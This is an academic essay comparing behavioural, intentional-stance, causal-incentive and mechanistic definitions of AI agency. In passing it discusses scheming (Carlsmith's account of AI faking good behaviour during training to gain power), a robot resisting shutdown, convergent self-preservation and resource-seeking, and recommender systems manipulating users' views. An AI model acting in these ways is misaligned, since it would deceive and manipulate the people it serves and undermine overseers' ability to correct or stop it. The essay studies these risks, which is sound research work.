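Once we know the decisions and utilities, we can use the graph to find what an agent has an incentive to control. The mouse has an incentive to control its position, because its choice affects its position and its position affects whether it eats. Tom Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. An agent can have such an incentive to control a variable only if a path runs from its decision, through that variable, to its utility.

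Everitt and colleagues applied this in 2021 to content-recommendation systems. A system trained to get clicks might push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for real clicks. In their graph, recommendations still affect the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect the system's utility. They concluded that the system had no incentive to control people's opinions, and judged the design safe for that reason.

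Kenton and colleagues added the mechanism nodes and found a gap in the argument. Engineers commonly build a user model from records of past clicks, and those records reflect how people's opinions respond to recommendations. If people responded differently, the model would predict different clicks and the system would learn a different policy. The policy therefore adapts to how recommendations change people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as influencing people in a goal-directed way. Everitt and colleagues probably had a different kind of user model in mind, but their graph is the same for both kinds. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust arguments from these simpler graphs only if the mechanisms of the non-decision variables don't depend on other mechanisms.

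Mistakes about which parts are agents can also mislead us about incentives. In a common design for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. If we model only the critic as an agent, with accurate estimates as its goal, the graph implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, which is wrong. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, a critic whose utility is accuracy and an actor whose utility is the critic's estimate for its action. If we leave the estimates out of the model, we get one agent whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate at different levels of detail.

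### From incentives to intentions

An agent may have an incentive to control something without having acted for that reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of graph to define what an agent intends when it acts. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

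Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would no longer want the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still want it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money and didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would reach it. The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that resists being switched off in order to finish fetching coffee intends to stay on, because it could have skipped resisting if staying on were guaranteed.

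Sometimes no single outcome is reason enough. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax, and she would keep her money if she could have only one of these. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that together make the alternative just as good, and require that no smaller set would do, which excludes the newsletter. They do the same with circumstances, so that lucky results don't count as intended. The condition is

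E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed in W]

where π is the policy that the agent followed and π̂ is one that it could have followed instead. The right-hand side is how well π̂ would do if, in the circumstances W, the outcomes Y came out just as they would have under π. Both Y and W must be as small as possible.

We can try this on Kenton and colleagues' mouse, which gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it chooses right and 30 per cent if it chooses left. When it chooses right, it keeps its footing and finds the cheese there 67.5 per cent of the time, and slips left and lands on the cheese another 2.5 per cent. If choosing left were guaranteed to bring the cheese in the first case too, it would succeed 97.5 per cent of the time and be at least as good as choosing right, so the mouse intended to get the cheese in that case. Guaranteeing only the second case would raise left's success rate to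 just 32.5 per cent, and adding it to the first is unnecessary. The definition therefore treats success by slipping as luck, which seems right.

This version of the definition refers to the agent's own beliefs. Suppose Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. We can rarely inspect an AI system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that does as well as possible under every change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

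Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. Other researchers had trained a system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. With the coin directly in front of it, and so guaranteed, the system still carried on to the end of the level, so the coin alone was not its reason for going right. A system trained with coins in many places did change course. In principle, Ward and colleagues should have checked every set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, but they say this is infeasible.

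Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4 in a few short conversations. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical attention. In a game where GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana", it hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, and it kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

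The definition fits another conversation less well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, in which case it had no such intention. Alternatively, it may have recognised them from the start, and the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the intention may have been real. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. This is a general problem with testing language models by editing prompts, because the text that guarantees an outcome can also change what the model believes or which goal it pursues.

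### Search and represented goals

A mouse could pass Kenton and colleagues' test without picturing the cheese. It could try each square for a while and repeat whichever choice had led to food, and it would still switch sides after the cheese moved. To call the mouse an agent on the mechanistic notion, we also need to know how it switches.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an influential mechanistic account in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. This depends on the algorithm the system runs, so two systems with the same inputs and outputs may differ in whether they are optimisers. A chess program that generates possible moves and scores the resulting positions is an optimiser.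 The AlphaGo policy network plays without such a search, so it appears not to be an optimiser, although it counts as an agent on the intentional-stance notion.

Hubinger and colleagues wanted the definition for an argument about training. A learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters for ones that score well on the objective its designers chose. The network it produces might also be an optimiser, one that searches through plans. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and ask when training will produce one and what its objective will be. A definition based on behaviour in training would be of little use here, since a network could do well in training while searching for plans that serve some other objective.

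As a definition of an agent, it is probably too broad. Flint's program for computing √2 searches for a number that minimises a function written into its code, so it qualifies as an optimiser, but few people would call it an agent. The definition may also be too narrow, because it requires goals to be "explicitly represented". Someone who keeps promises out of habit, or who always cooks too much for guests, may have goals that are not represented that way anywhere in their brain.

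Later accounts involve more kinds of machinery and are less specific about how it must work. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo listed six traits of goal-directed systems: self-awareness (understanding that one is part of the world), planning, consequentialism (choosing plans by the value of their results), scale (taking account of distant and long-term effects), coherence (acting as a whole on the chosen plan) and flexibility (adapting the plan as circumstances change). Each comes in degrees, so a system can have a lot of one and little of another. Kenton and colleagues remark that such systems are agents in a much stronger sense than their own definition requires, and that each trait is open to interpretation. The list isn't purely mechanistic, since we could detect flexibility from the outside.

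We can also divide an agent into parts by function. It needs goals, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. A person combines all four, but they can also be divided among different people or systems. When a driver follows a navigation app, the driver supplies the destination and the means of getting there, and the app plans the route without having a destination of its own. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma according to the patient's wishes plans and acts in pursuit of someone else's goals. In a company, the legal duty to shareholders provides a goal and the board makes the plans.

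In AI products built from a language model, software tools and a program that calls the model repeatedly, the goal is often a sentence in the prompt. The product as a whole then has an explicitly represented goal in a literal sense, since anyone can read it, but this doesn't show that the model has a goal. The ability to plan isn't enough to show this either. A model that describes a bank robbery in a story has produced a plan, but the plan doesn't guide what the model does next. Whether the product counts as an agent on the mechanistic notion therefore depends partly on where we draw its boundary.

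### Clean and messy machinery

Even inside a single system, the parts may not be separate. Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He describes an ideal case, which he calls clean goal-directedness, in which a system has a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. The engine contains the system's knowledge, skills and ability to work out means to ends. Changing the goal in the slot would smoothly redirect the whole engine.

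A messily goal-directed system pursues goals through a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, each triggered by particular circumstances, so it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are skills or beliefs. Carlsmith relates this to an older distinction between flexible systems and "sphex-ish" ones, named after a wasp whose apparently purposeful routine is said to break down after slight interference. He admits that he isn't fully clear about the distinction. All computation consists of small steps that don't look goal-directed, so even a clean system could look messy if we examined it too closely.

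Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle of this range. People can work out how to do a task they have never seen, which suggests a general ability to reason from goals to means. But they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar, and financial traders rely on instincts they couldn't justify step by step. Such instincts can beat explicit reasoning in the market where a trader acquired them but fail in another. Carlsmith therefore expects varied tasks to favour explicit reasoning, and a need for speed in familiar conditions to favour habits. He thinks AI systems at or somewhat above the human level will probably remain messy to some extent.

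One of his examples shows how closely goals and skills can be linked. Bob, who cares deeply about animals, takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Fred is just as clever and fit, but he doesn't care about animals and loves the work. Bob tries as hard as he can, but he will probably do the job worse because his compassion slows and distracts him. We couldn't describe this difference by giving the two men the same general ability to pursue goals and changing only the goals.

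If Carlsmith is right about humans, a mechanistic definition that requires an objective to be represented explicitly and separately from everything else may exclude some human behaviour that everyone regards as agency. The definition could instead allow goals spread across many habits, but then it would be hard to say what mechanism to look for, and the main evidence that a set of habits amounts to a goal may be the system's behaviour.

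Carlsmith thinks messiness matters for particular predictions, though he doesn't find it reassuring in itself, since humans are messy and still seek power. An AI system that fakes good behaviour has to base that behaviour on a calculation about its own future and be ready to drop it when the calculation changes. That may require cleaner goal-directedness than an ordinary helpful assistant needs, because habits could produce much of an assistant's good behaviour directly.

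### Planning inside neural networks

The mechanistic notion concerns what is inside a system, so interpretability research, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, can test it. Bush and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The network learned from rewards without an explicit model of the game, unlike systems such as MuZero, which learn a model and use it to look ahead. Networks of this type had already behaved as if they were planning, but behaviour alone couldn't show whether they were.

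Bush and colleagues first asked what a planner in this game would need to represent, and chose the direction in which the player will step onto each square and the direction in which it will push a box off each square. They trained simple classifiers to read these directions from the network's internal activity, and found that the network represents them before it makes the moves. Together, the directions form a route for the player and its boxes. They also saw the network build and revise such routes as it computed.

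A classifier can find information that a network holds but never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity to represent a different plan, and this steered its moves. This is the strongest part of their case, because it shows that the represented plan helps to cause the behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard failed to read a network's task from its raw weights, whereas Bush and colleagues examined activity on particular puzzles and knew in advance what they were looking for.

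In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", and before the model began the second line, they found internal activity corresponding to the words "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

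Both studies are good evidence against the view that such networks only react to the present moment. They don't show that either network is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which also requires an explicit objective and a search for options that score well on it. The Sokoban network represents routes from boxes to targets, and the targets are visible in the picture it receives. Reading or editing those routes doesn't show whether the network compares possible routes against a represented aim of getting every box onto a target, or has learned a procedure that extends routes towards targets without representing that aim anywhere.

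The language model seems to have had two candidate words available, which is a little like a search, but the experiments don't show that it scored them against an objective. "Rabbit" was a target for one line of verse, which doesn't explain why the model rhymed at all. It may have represented an aim such as pleasing the reader, or it may simply have had a habit of continuing couplets as couplets.

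To find a final goal, researchers would need to find internal activity they could change to redirect the network's plans in many different situations without making it worse at planning. This would amount to finding Carlsmith's goal slot. The experiment with "green" comes close on a small scale, because the model composed a new line to suit the new word, but the change redirected only that line.

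## Do the four notions agree about the same systems?

Under all four notions, an adult human is an agent and a rock that happens to block a pipe is not. They differ on most cases in between. The table shows how each notion classifies six systems. Where a cell names a source, the classification is that source's own. The others come from applying the notion's definition to the system, and a careful reader might apply it differently.

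The lookup table lists every history of observations that some agent could have and what that agent would do next after each one, and it acts by finding the matching entry. The language-model agent is a language model with frozen weights, connected to software tools and to a program that calls it repeatedly.

| System | Behavioural | Intentional-stance | Causal-incentive | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
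| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes, per Kenton and colleagues | Yes, at least when planning |
| Rock blocking a pipe | No | No | No, per Kenton and colleagues | No |
| Installed thermostat | Yes | Tie, per *Agents and Devices* | No, per Kenton and colleagues | No |
| Lookup table copying an agent | Yes, per Shimi's early view | Yes | Depends on what the entries cover | No |
| Frozen reinforcement-learning policy | Yes, in familiar conditions | Yes for AlphaGo's policy network, per *Agents and Devices* | In general no, per Kenton and colleagues | Depends on the network |
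| Language-model agent | Yes, for many tasks | Yes | Yes, if the prompt counts as background | Unclear |

### Reasons for the verdicts

Humans pass the causal-incentive test because they usually change what they do once they learn that their actions have new consequences. Kenton and colleagues add that a person can be almost perfectly agentic in one context and as easy to manipulate as a tool in another. The mechanistic verdict is the least certain of the four because so much human behaviour is habitual.

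If we pull the rock out of the pipe, it doesn't go back. A strong current might push a slightly dislodged rock back into place, which would make the rock a weak optimising system like the ball in the valley. But no tiny change to the rock would give it a different target, so a behavioural definition that requires retargetability still excludes the rock.

Kenton and colleagues object that the calculation in *Agents and Devices* could count the rock as an agent. They also object that a system with very few possible behaviours already has so short a description that adding a goal can't shorten it. If so, the calculation seems not to count the rock as an agent after all, because "stays put" is about as short as a description gets. The rock also has a MEG score of zero, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that a stone that craves cheese but can't move may score zero too. The rock in the pipe would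 score above zero only if we counted moving aside as one of its options.

The thermostat fits the behavioural notion well. It heats more when someone opens a window, and we can give it a new target by turning the dial. This verdict applies to the thermostat, heater and room together, because *The ground of optimization* defines optimising systems as wholes. For Kenton and colleagues, the device alone isn't an agent, but the device together with its design process is. So part of the disagreement in this row is about which system to judge. The mechanistic notion excludes the thermostat because it has a setpoint but doesn't search over plans.

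*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* also excludes the thermostat, but on the grounds that it reacts to its input without memory. The paper is inconsistent about this. It lists on/off thermostats among memoryless systems and "bang-bang" thermostats, an engineering term for the same thing, among systems with memory. Its simulated thermostat turns on and off on a fixed schedule, regardless of the input. These errors don't change the conclusion, because the paper requires an agent to change its own rules, and neither kind of thermostat does.

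The lookup table behaves exactly as the original agent would, so it gets the same verdict as the original under the first two notions. It contains no search, so it is not an agent under the mechanistic notion. The causal-incentive verdict depends on how the table is indexed. If its actions start to have different effects, a table indexed only by the latest observation will keep responding to each observation as before. A table indexed by whole histories also has entries for histories in which the agent discovers the change. Those entries contain the actions the original would then have taken, so the table adapts whenever the original would have.

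A frozen policy can steer well in conditions like those it trained in, but frozen weights alone don't determine whether a system is an agent on the behavioural notion. *The ground of optimization* gives a network that identifies faces as an example of an AI system that isn't an optimising system, and a robot with the goal of moving a ball as an example of an agent. Both could run on frozen weights, but the robot's outputs change its later inputs, so it can correct its course. On the causal-incentive notion, the policy isn't an agent because it no longer adapts when the effects of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues do count the training process, which would have adapted, as an agent. On the mechanistic notion, the answer varies from network to network. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network represents plans that guide its moves, but other networks may not.

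A language-model agent that writes software typically runs a test, edits the code if it fails, and runs the test again. This behavior is enough to meet the first two notions. It is unclear whether the agent meets the mechanistic notion, since nobody has shown that the model compares plans against the goal in its prompt.

### Can a prompt change a frozen policy?

Suppose we tell a language-model agent in its prompt that two commands are swapped, so that "archive" now deletes a file and "delete" now archives it. If we then ask it to archive a file, a competent model will use "delete". Its weights haven't changed, but it acts differently because its actions have new effects.

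Whether the model's policy has changed depends on whether we count the notice in its prompt as an observation. Let c be the notice, o whatever the model reads afterwards, and π(c, o) the action it takes. If the notice is an observation, the policy is the whole function π, which has not changed. If the notice is part of the background, the policy is the rule that takes o to π(c, o) with c held fixed, so a new notice gives a new policy.

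Kenton and colleagues' own test favours the second reading. They treat a change in how the world works as one that lasts through every trial, and a notice that stays in the prompt lasts just as long. They also point out that we can easily tell people, in ordinary language, that their actions have new consequences. People who hear such news act differently with the same brains, so it would be odd to say that they adapt while the model doesn't. The paper's wording is compatible with this reading, since it says that *most* reinforcement-learning agents would need retraining to pursue a different policy, and that a learnt policy is not an agent *in general*.

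This may count too many systems as agents. The thermostat for a reversible heat pump often has a switch marked "heat" and "cool", and flipping it reverses the device's rule. If a notice in a prompt can make a model an agent, perhaps the switch can do the same for the thermostat. The switch supplies the new response directly, for one change that the designers foresaw, while the notice describes only what the commands now do and leaves the model to work out what follows for its task. But the two systems differ in the range of changes they can handle, so there is probably no sharp line between them.

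A fair test would therefore describe the new effects without recommending a response, and would use changes that are unlikely to have appeared in the model's training. An added sentence may still change which goal the model pursues as well as what it believes, a problem that Ward and colleagues encountered with GPT-4.

We could instead omit the notice and let the model discover the swapped commands by trying them. The model can learn from earlier attempts if a record of them stays in its context. If the program clears the context after each attempt, the model will keep making the same mistake. The same weights can therefore pass in one product and fail in another, so the verdict applies to the product, including any memory it keeps.

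### Principles in conflict

People who define agency usually want to keep several principles: knowing that something is an agent should help us predict what it will do, agents should adapt, their goals should be inside them, and whether something is an agent shouldn't depend on who is looking. Humans satisfy all of these fairly well, which may be why the principles seem to belong together.

The prediction and inner-goals notions disagree about the lookup table. If an agent is anything whose behavior we predict best by attributing goals to it, the table is as much an agent as the original. If an agent must have goals inside it, the table isn't one, and some systems that behave exactly like agents are not agents. The conflict matters little in practice because nobody will ever build the table, but we still have to say which principle belongs to the definition of agency and which only describes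 the usual case.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* argues that behaviour is an inadequate guide to agency, because the best poker player at the table may lose through bad cards, and agents built to visit as wide a range of actions and states as possible may do as well as agents built to maximise reward, for quite different internal reasons. These examples support the argument less than they seem to. The poker player would have won with other cards, and a behavioural notion already covers what a system would do in other circumstances. The wide-ranging agents behave more variedly than the reward-maximisers, so the second example does not show different machinery producing the same behaviour.

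A third example from the same paper is harder to answer. A brain keeps its capacity for agency when the body can't carry out its actions. A paralysed person is still an agent, but wouldn't move differently if movements had new effects. The philosopher Tugby sees this as a general difficulty, because the cybernetic theory of goals seems to need statements about what a system *would* do, and it is hard to find a version that avoids counterexamples without becoming circular or trivial. Philosophers have had much the same trouble defining dispositions such as fragility, since a fragile glass packed in foam wouldn't break if we dropped it. We can add "unless something interferes", but we may not be able to say what counts as interfering with an agent until we know what it is trying to do.

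The principle that goals are inside the system also runs into difficulties, even with mice. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Whether cheese is its goal depends partly on which yellow things are around it, and not only on its brain. They also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found activity in mouse brains that tracks how far the animal has got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. One could reply that progress is always towards something, and that the mouse must at least register having arrived. Even so, a researcher who looked for a stored picture of the cheese might well find nothing. Different systems, or even one system at different times, may pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a test that looks for one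 kind of mechanism can miss the others.

Prediction and adaptation conflict over the frozen policy. "It wants to win at Go" predicts AlphaGo's policy network well, but the network would play the same way if we reversed the rule for who wins. Abel and colleagues observe that the policy can also count as adaptive. If any change in output counts as adapting, a policy adapts whenever it meets a new situation. If only a change in how it maps inputs to actions counts, it never adapts, because it always responds to the same input with the same action. They conclude that whether a system adapts depends on a choice the observer makes first, so the second principle now conflicts with the fourth.

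*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* rejects this conclusion in a footnote because it makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The paper offers an objective condition instead. A system can be an agent only if it changes the rule it uses to transform its input, and does so in response to its own activity. A system that has a memory but follows a fixed rule does not meet this condition.

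The paper's examples show that this condition needs the same prior choice. One is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The paper counts this as a memory with a fixed rule. It then adds two quantities that slowly adjust the strength and offset of the incoming signal, and counts the result as a device that changes its own rule. But these quantities also follow fixed equations, so if we treat them as more memory, the second device has a fixed rule too. The paper treats them as part of the rule, apparently because they change slowly and control how the device responds, which is sensible but still a choice. The paper also lists recurrent neural networks among the systems that change their own rules, although a trained network of this type normally runs with fixed weights and only its memory changes.

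The fourth principle could still hold in a weaker form, in which two observers who draw the same boundary and choose the same variables must reach the same verdict. But this doesn't determine which boundary they should draw. Abel and colleagues repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

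### Counting the creation process as part of the system

Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat suggests that we could reduce the disagreement by judging every system together with the process that created it. They say the notion of agency relevant to detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes that process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

This works surprisingly well across the whole table. A thermostat together with its designers satisfies every notion, since the designers have goals, make plans and would have built it differently for a different heater. A frozen policy together with its training also passes. Training steers many different starting networks towards good performance, we can predict its results from the reward, and it would have produced another policy in another environment. Training even satisfies Hubinger and colleagues'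 mechanistic definition, since they count learning algorithms as optimisers. The language-model agent passes for similar reasons. The lookup table passes if we include the agent it copies, because that agent did the planning that the table lacks.

The rock still fails, as it should, but less easily than one might expect. Suppose it tumbled down a stream with thousands of others, and the smaller ones went through the pipe while this one stuck. A wider pipe would have caught a bigger rock, so the stream "adapts" the size of the blockage to the size of the pipe. Kenton and colleagues' full test handles this case better than the one-line version because it also checks whether the adaptation would stop if the blockage no longer affected anything. Here it wouldn't stop, because even if a pump kept the water below the pipe flowing at a constant rate, a wider pipe would still catch a bigger rock.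 The stream therefore doesn't select rocks for their effect on the flow, and it isn't an agent.

So the repair brings the notions into near agreement on all six systems, but partly by changing the systems. A hammer together with its maker also passes, because the maker would have shaped it differently if nails were softer. Once the system includes a human designer, we learn very little about the hammer or the thermostat by calling the whole system an agent.

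Machine training is a better case for the repair, because the algorithm does much of the adapting without a person. The drawback is that the agent is then the training process, not the model that people use. A company might train a warehouse robot, shut down the training computers and ship the robot. If a mechanic later fits motors that turn the opposite way, the robot will still follow its old policy and drive into the shelves. Training with those motors would have produced a policy that suits them. We can use the repaired concept to work out what the company would have got from different training, but not to predict what the robot will do today. We gave up some of the first principle, that agency predicts behaviour, to make the notions agree.

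It also becomes unclear whose goal we are describing. Ward and colleagues' CoinRun system, for example, carried on past its coin. The goal is the coin if we look at how training responds to changes in the reward, but it appears to be the end of the level if we watch the trained system play. If we count training and policy as one agent, we have to choose between these goals or credit the agent with both. A language-model agent has a version of the same problem. Its training adapted the weights to whatever the developers rewarded, and the finished product adapts within minutes to what its prompt says about the file it has to archive.

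We also have to decide how far back the creation process goes. This hardly matters for a human being, because an adult who learns of new consequences adapts without any help from evolution, but it determines whether a thermostat counts as an agent. We could limit this problem by including the creation process only while it is still running. A model that its developers retrain every week on records of its own use would then be part of an agent, although one that takes a week to adapt. We would again judge the warehouse robot without its creation process, and the four notions would disagree about it as they did before the repair.

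## What is the case for a single concept of agency?

People can disagree about whether a frozen policy is an agent and still share one concept of agency. Two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has measles mean the same thing by "measles", even if one is going by the rash and the other by a blood test. Similarly, steering towards a target, predictability, adaptation and internal machinery might be four signs of one property, and these signs usually, but not always, occur together.

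Wentworth gave a practical reason for wanting a concept that general. He argued that AI alignment aims to build AI that does what humans want, and that we can't state this aim without supposing that humans have goals. A notion of goal-directedness that fitted only machines would be of little use for alignment. I think this supports a shared notion of a goal more than a shared notion of an agent. For example, we can check a robot's purchases against a shopping list, even though the list isn't an agent.

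### A core concept or a cluster of traits

Shimi expected to find a single core concept, and he considered two ways of looking for it. One was to define goal-directedness as whatever property of goal-directed systems the arguments about AI risk rely on. The other was to turn intuitions about goal-directedness into a definition and see whether the arguments still work. He tried the first approach, which he called the backward one, on Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI systems with very different goals will all try to improve themselves and become more rational. He could extract only that a goal-directed system does things that help it reach its goal. That was the intuition he had hoped to clarify, so he went back to working from intuitions.

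Ngo doubted that the two approaches were distinct, because using only intuitions about humans would probably miss important ideas, and using intuitions about superintelligent machines already involves thinking about risk. He also doubted that agency had a core to find. Nobody has a formal definition of tables or democracy, and philosophers have spent centuries looking for a definition of knowledge. He proposed treating agency as a loose cluster of traits, working out which are most useful to include and how they interact, and then doing the same for each trait. Philosophers call this kind of work conceptual engineering, and Carnap's explication is an early form of it. Ngo wanted to find traits that make an AI system much more dangerous but only slightly more capable, so that developers could train systems without them. He needed to understand the traits to do this, but hardly needed to decide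 which systems are agents.

Shimi conceded that his distinction was shaky, but he still thought goal-directedness probably had a core. He modeled his approach on that of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who has written formal accounts of knowledge and causation. Halpern starts with a core idea and then adjusts it to the problem he wants to solve, even if the result looks odd compared with ordinary usage. Shimi expected the core of goal-directedness to be close to the human kind, and thought it would be more efficient to find that core first and then adapt it to AI safety than to build a special-purpose concept from the start.

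Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, cared less about intuitions than about finding a definition that makes sense of the standard arguments about AI risk. He said that if there is no such definition, the arguments are wrong. He worried that Shimi's tests would rule out definitions that work in the arguments. Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to show that no definition works. He preferred to formalise what people seem to mean and try the arguments on that. If the arguments failed with that definition, he would take it as strong evidence that they fail in general. Kokotajlo thought that trying hard to find a definition that works, and failing, would be at least as good evidence.

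Kokotajlo's rough definition may also be the best candidate for a core. His standard example of a goal-directed system represents a way the world could be, compares plans for bringing it about, and acts on one of them. Anything "relevantly similar" to that system is goal-directed too. Shimi thought this was just the intentional stance. Kokotajlo answered that Dennett had picked one kind of similarity, being predictable in the same way. Picking similar machinery instead gives the mechanistic notion, and picking similar steering gives the behavioural one.

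This would explain why the notions classify people and rocks the same way but differ on much in between, since a person who is planning is the standard example and a rock doesn't resemble it at all. But several concepts can share a standard example. A swimmer has good reason to group sharks with dolphins, which have a similar shape, and a zoologist has good reason to group them with rays, which have a similar anatomy. Kokotajlo saw that his definition raises the question of why we want to know whether a system is goal-directed. The case for a single concept requires that the answer always be the same, or at least that the different answers pick out the same systems.

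### What the uses have in common

Wentworth advised Shimi that if he wanted a general theory of goal-directedness, he should collect many examples and uses of the concept and find what they have in common, as Wentworth was doing for abstraction. If he wanted to solve only one or two problems, he should give the narrower concept its own name. Once he worked out what that concept had to do, he would probably not need to develop a general theory.

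Shimi later took up part of this advice. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* he wrote that he had been wrong to reject the backward approach, thanked Wentworth for pushing him, and set out what four uses require of the concept:

- Only highly goal-directed systems should have convergent subgoals, such as self-preservation and gaining resources, which help with most final goals.
- The concept should cover competent systems that fall short of the best possible policy, and even an average chess player, without covering every policy.
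- Hubinger and colleagues' arguments about mesa-optimisers should apply to every goal-directed system, including those that don't search internally.
- Approval-directed systems, which do whatever their overseer would approve of, should come out less goal-directed than systems that simply maximise something.

The first demand is that the goal-directed systems include everything with convergent subgoals, and the third is that they include only systems to which Hubinger and colleagues' arguments apply. One concept can meet both demands only if those arguments apply to everything with convergent subgoals. A planning program that engineers wrote by hand, objective included, rather than trained seems to be a counterexample. It might resist being switched off in order to finish its task, but Hubinger and colleagues worry about training that produces a system with a different objective from the one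 its designers chose.

The natural fix is to apply the third demand only to trained systems. This is what Shimi meant by fitting a core concept to a use, and it does not change the core. Bar-Hillel and Carnap could not do this with information, because their two conditions contradicted each other for the same pair of statements. So at least these two demands on goal-directedness are easier for a monist to reconcile than the demands on information were.

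Another way to look for a core is to ask what every definition requires. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes that an agent must change its own rules. It presents this as a requirement under a range of plausible definitions, without endorsing a particular one. The requirement doesn't hold for all four notions, because a frozen policy can be an agent under the behavioural and intentional-stance notions.

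*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead proposes one deliberately restrictive definition. An ordinary computer process just has a program, but an agent has goals, a memory and a "policy generator", which works out what to do from the goals, the memory and what the agent observes. The definition leaves out authority, such as whether an agent may set itself new subgoals, because authority depends on the agent's relationship with whoever it acts for. This definition may serve computer scientists well, but it covers only computational entities, so a biologist who studies bacteria can't use it. By Wentworth's advice, it should have a narrower name.

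### One definition with blanks

Abel and colleagues offer a different way to unify the concept of agency, in which everyone uses their four conditions (boundary, source of action, goal and adaptivity) and states the choices made in applying them. They call a set of these choices a reference frame, and they expect their conclusion to hold under any reasonable change to the four conditions.

Each choice can alter the result. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, though we could still describe falling over as the wall's action. A bird flapping its wings is a better candidate for the source of its own movement. A program also has more than one plausible boundary. If a learning algorithm uses a neural network to process what it observes, we can count the whole network as the agent, or count only the last few layers and treat the rest as part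 of the environment. The boundary researchers pick can change quantities they routinely calculate, including the best policy.

The following table fills in two frames for a thermostat. Both frames use the same boundary, so their different verdicts are about the same system.

| Choice | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sensor, switch and heater | Sensor, switch and heater |
| Source of action | The variables are temperature, switch and heat, so the device starts the heating | The variables include the person who set the dial, so the heating starts with that person |
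| Goal | Any state that the system restores after a disturbance | Only a target that the system can set for itself |
| Adaptivity | Any change of output when the input changes | Only a change in the rule from input to output |
| Verdict | Agent | Not an agent |

An agent has to meet every condition, so any one of the second frame's stricter choices would be enough to exclude the thermostat.

Agency might still be a single concept even if it depends on a reference frame, because velocity does too, and physicists use one concept of velocity for every frame. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train going at 100 is moving at 105 relative to the ground. We can convert one figure into the other, and the laws of motion are the same in both frames. But nobody has a rule for converting judgements about agency. If we know that a thermostat is an agent in one frame, we still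 have to examine it again to find out whether it is an agent in another.

Generalisations about agents don't carry over from one frame to another either. A finding that agents tend to gather resources, for example, can't be true of everything that counts as an agent in the first frame, because thermostats gather nothing, so anyone stating the finding has to specify the frame. By Carnap's test of fruitfulness, there are then many useful concepts, each of the form "agent in frame F".

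How unified the concept remains depends on what may fill the blanks. "Tall" also has a blank, because a tall jockey may be a short basketball player, but we always fill it with a group of people and compare heights in the same way. The blank for goals is much less restricted. We could fill it with Dennett's principle that a goal is meaningful if it helps us predict the system, or with Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the system explicitly represent its objective. If both are allowed, the frames only relabel the notions that a pluralist wants to keep separate.

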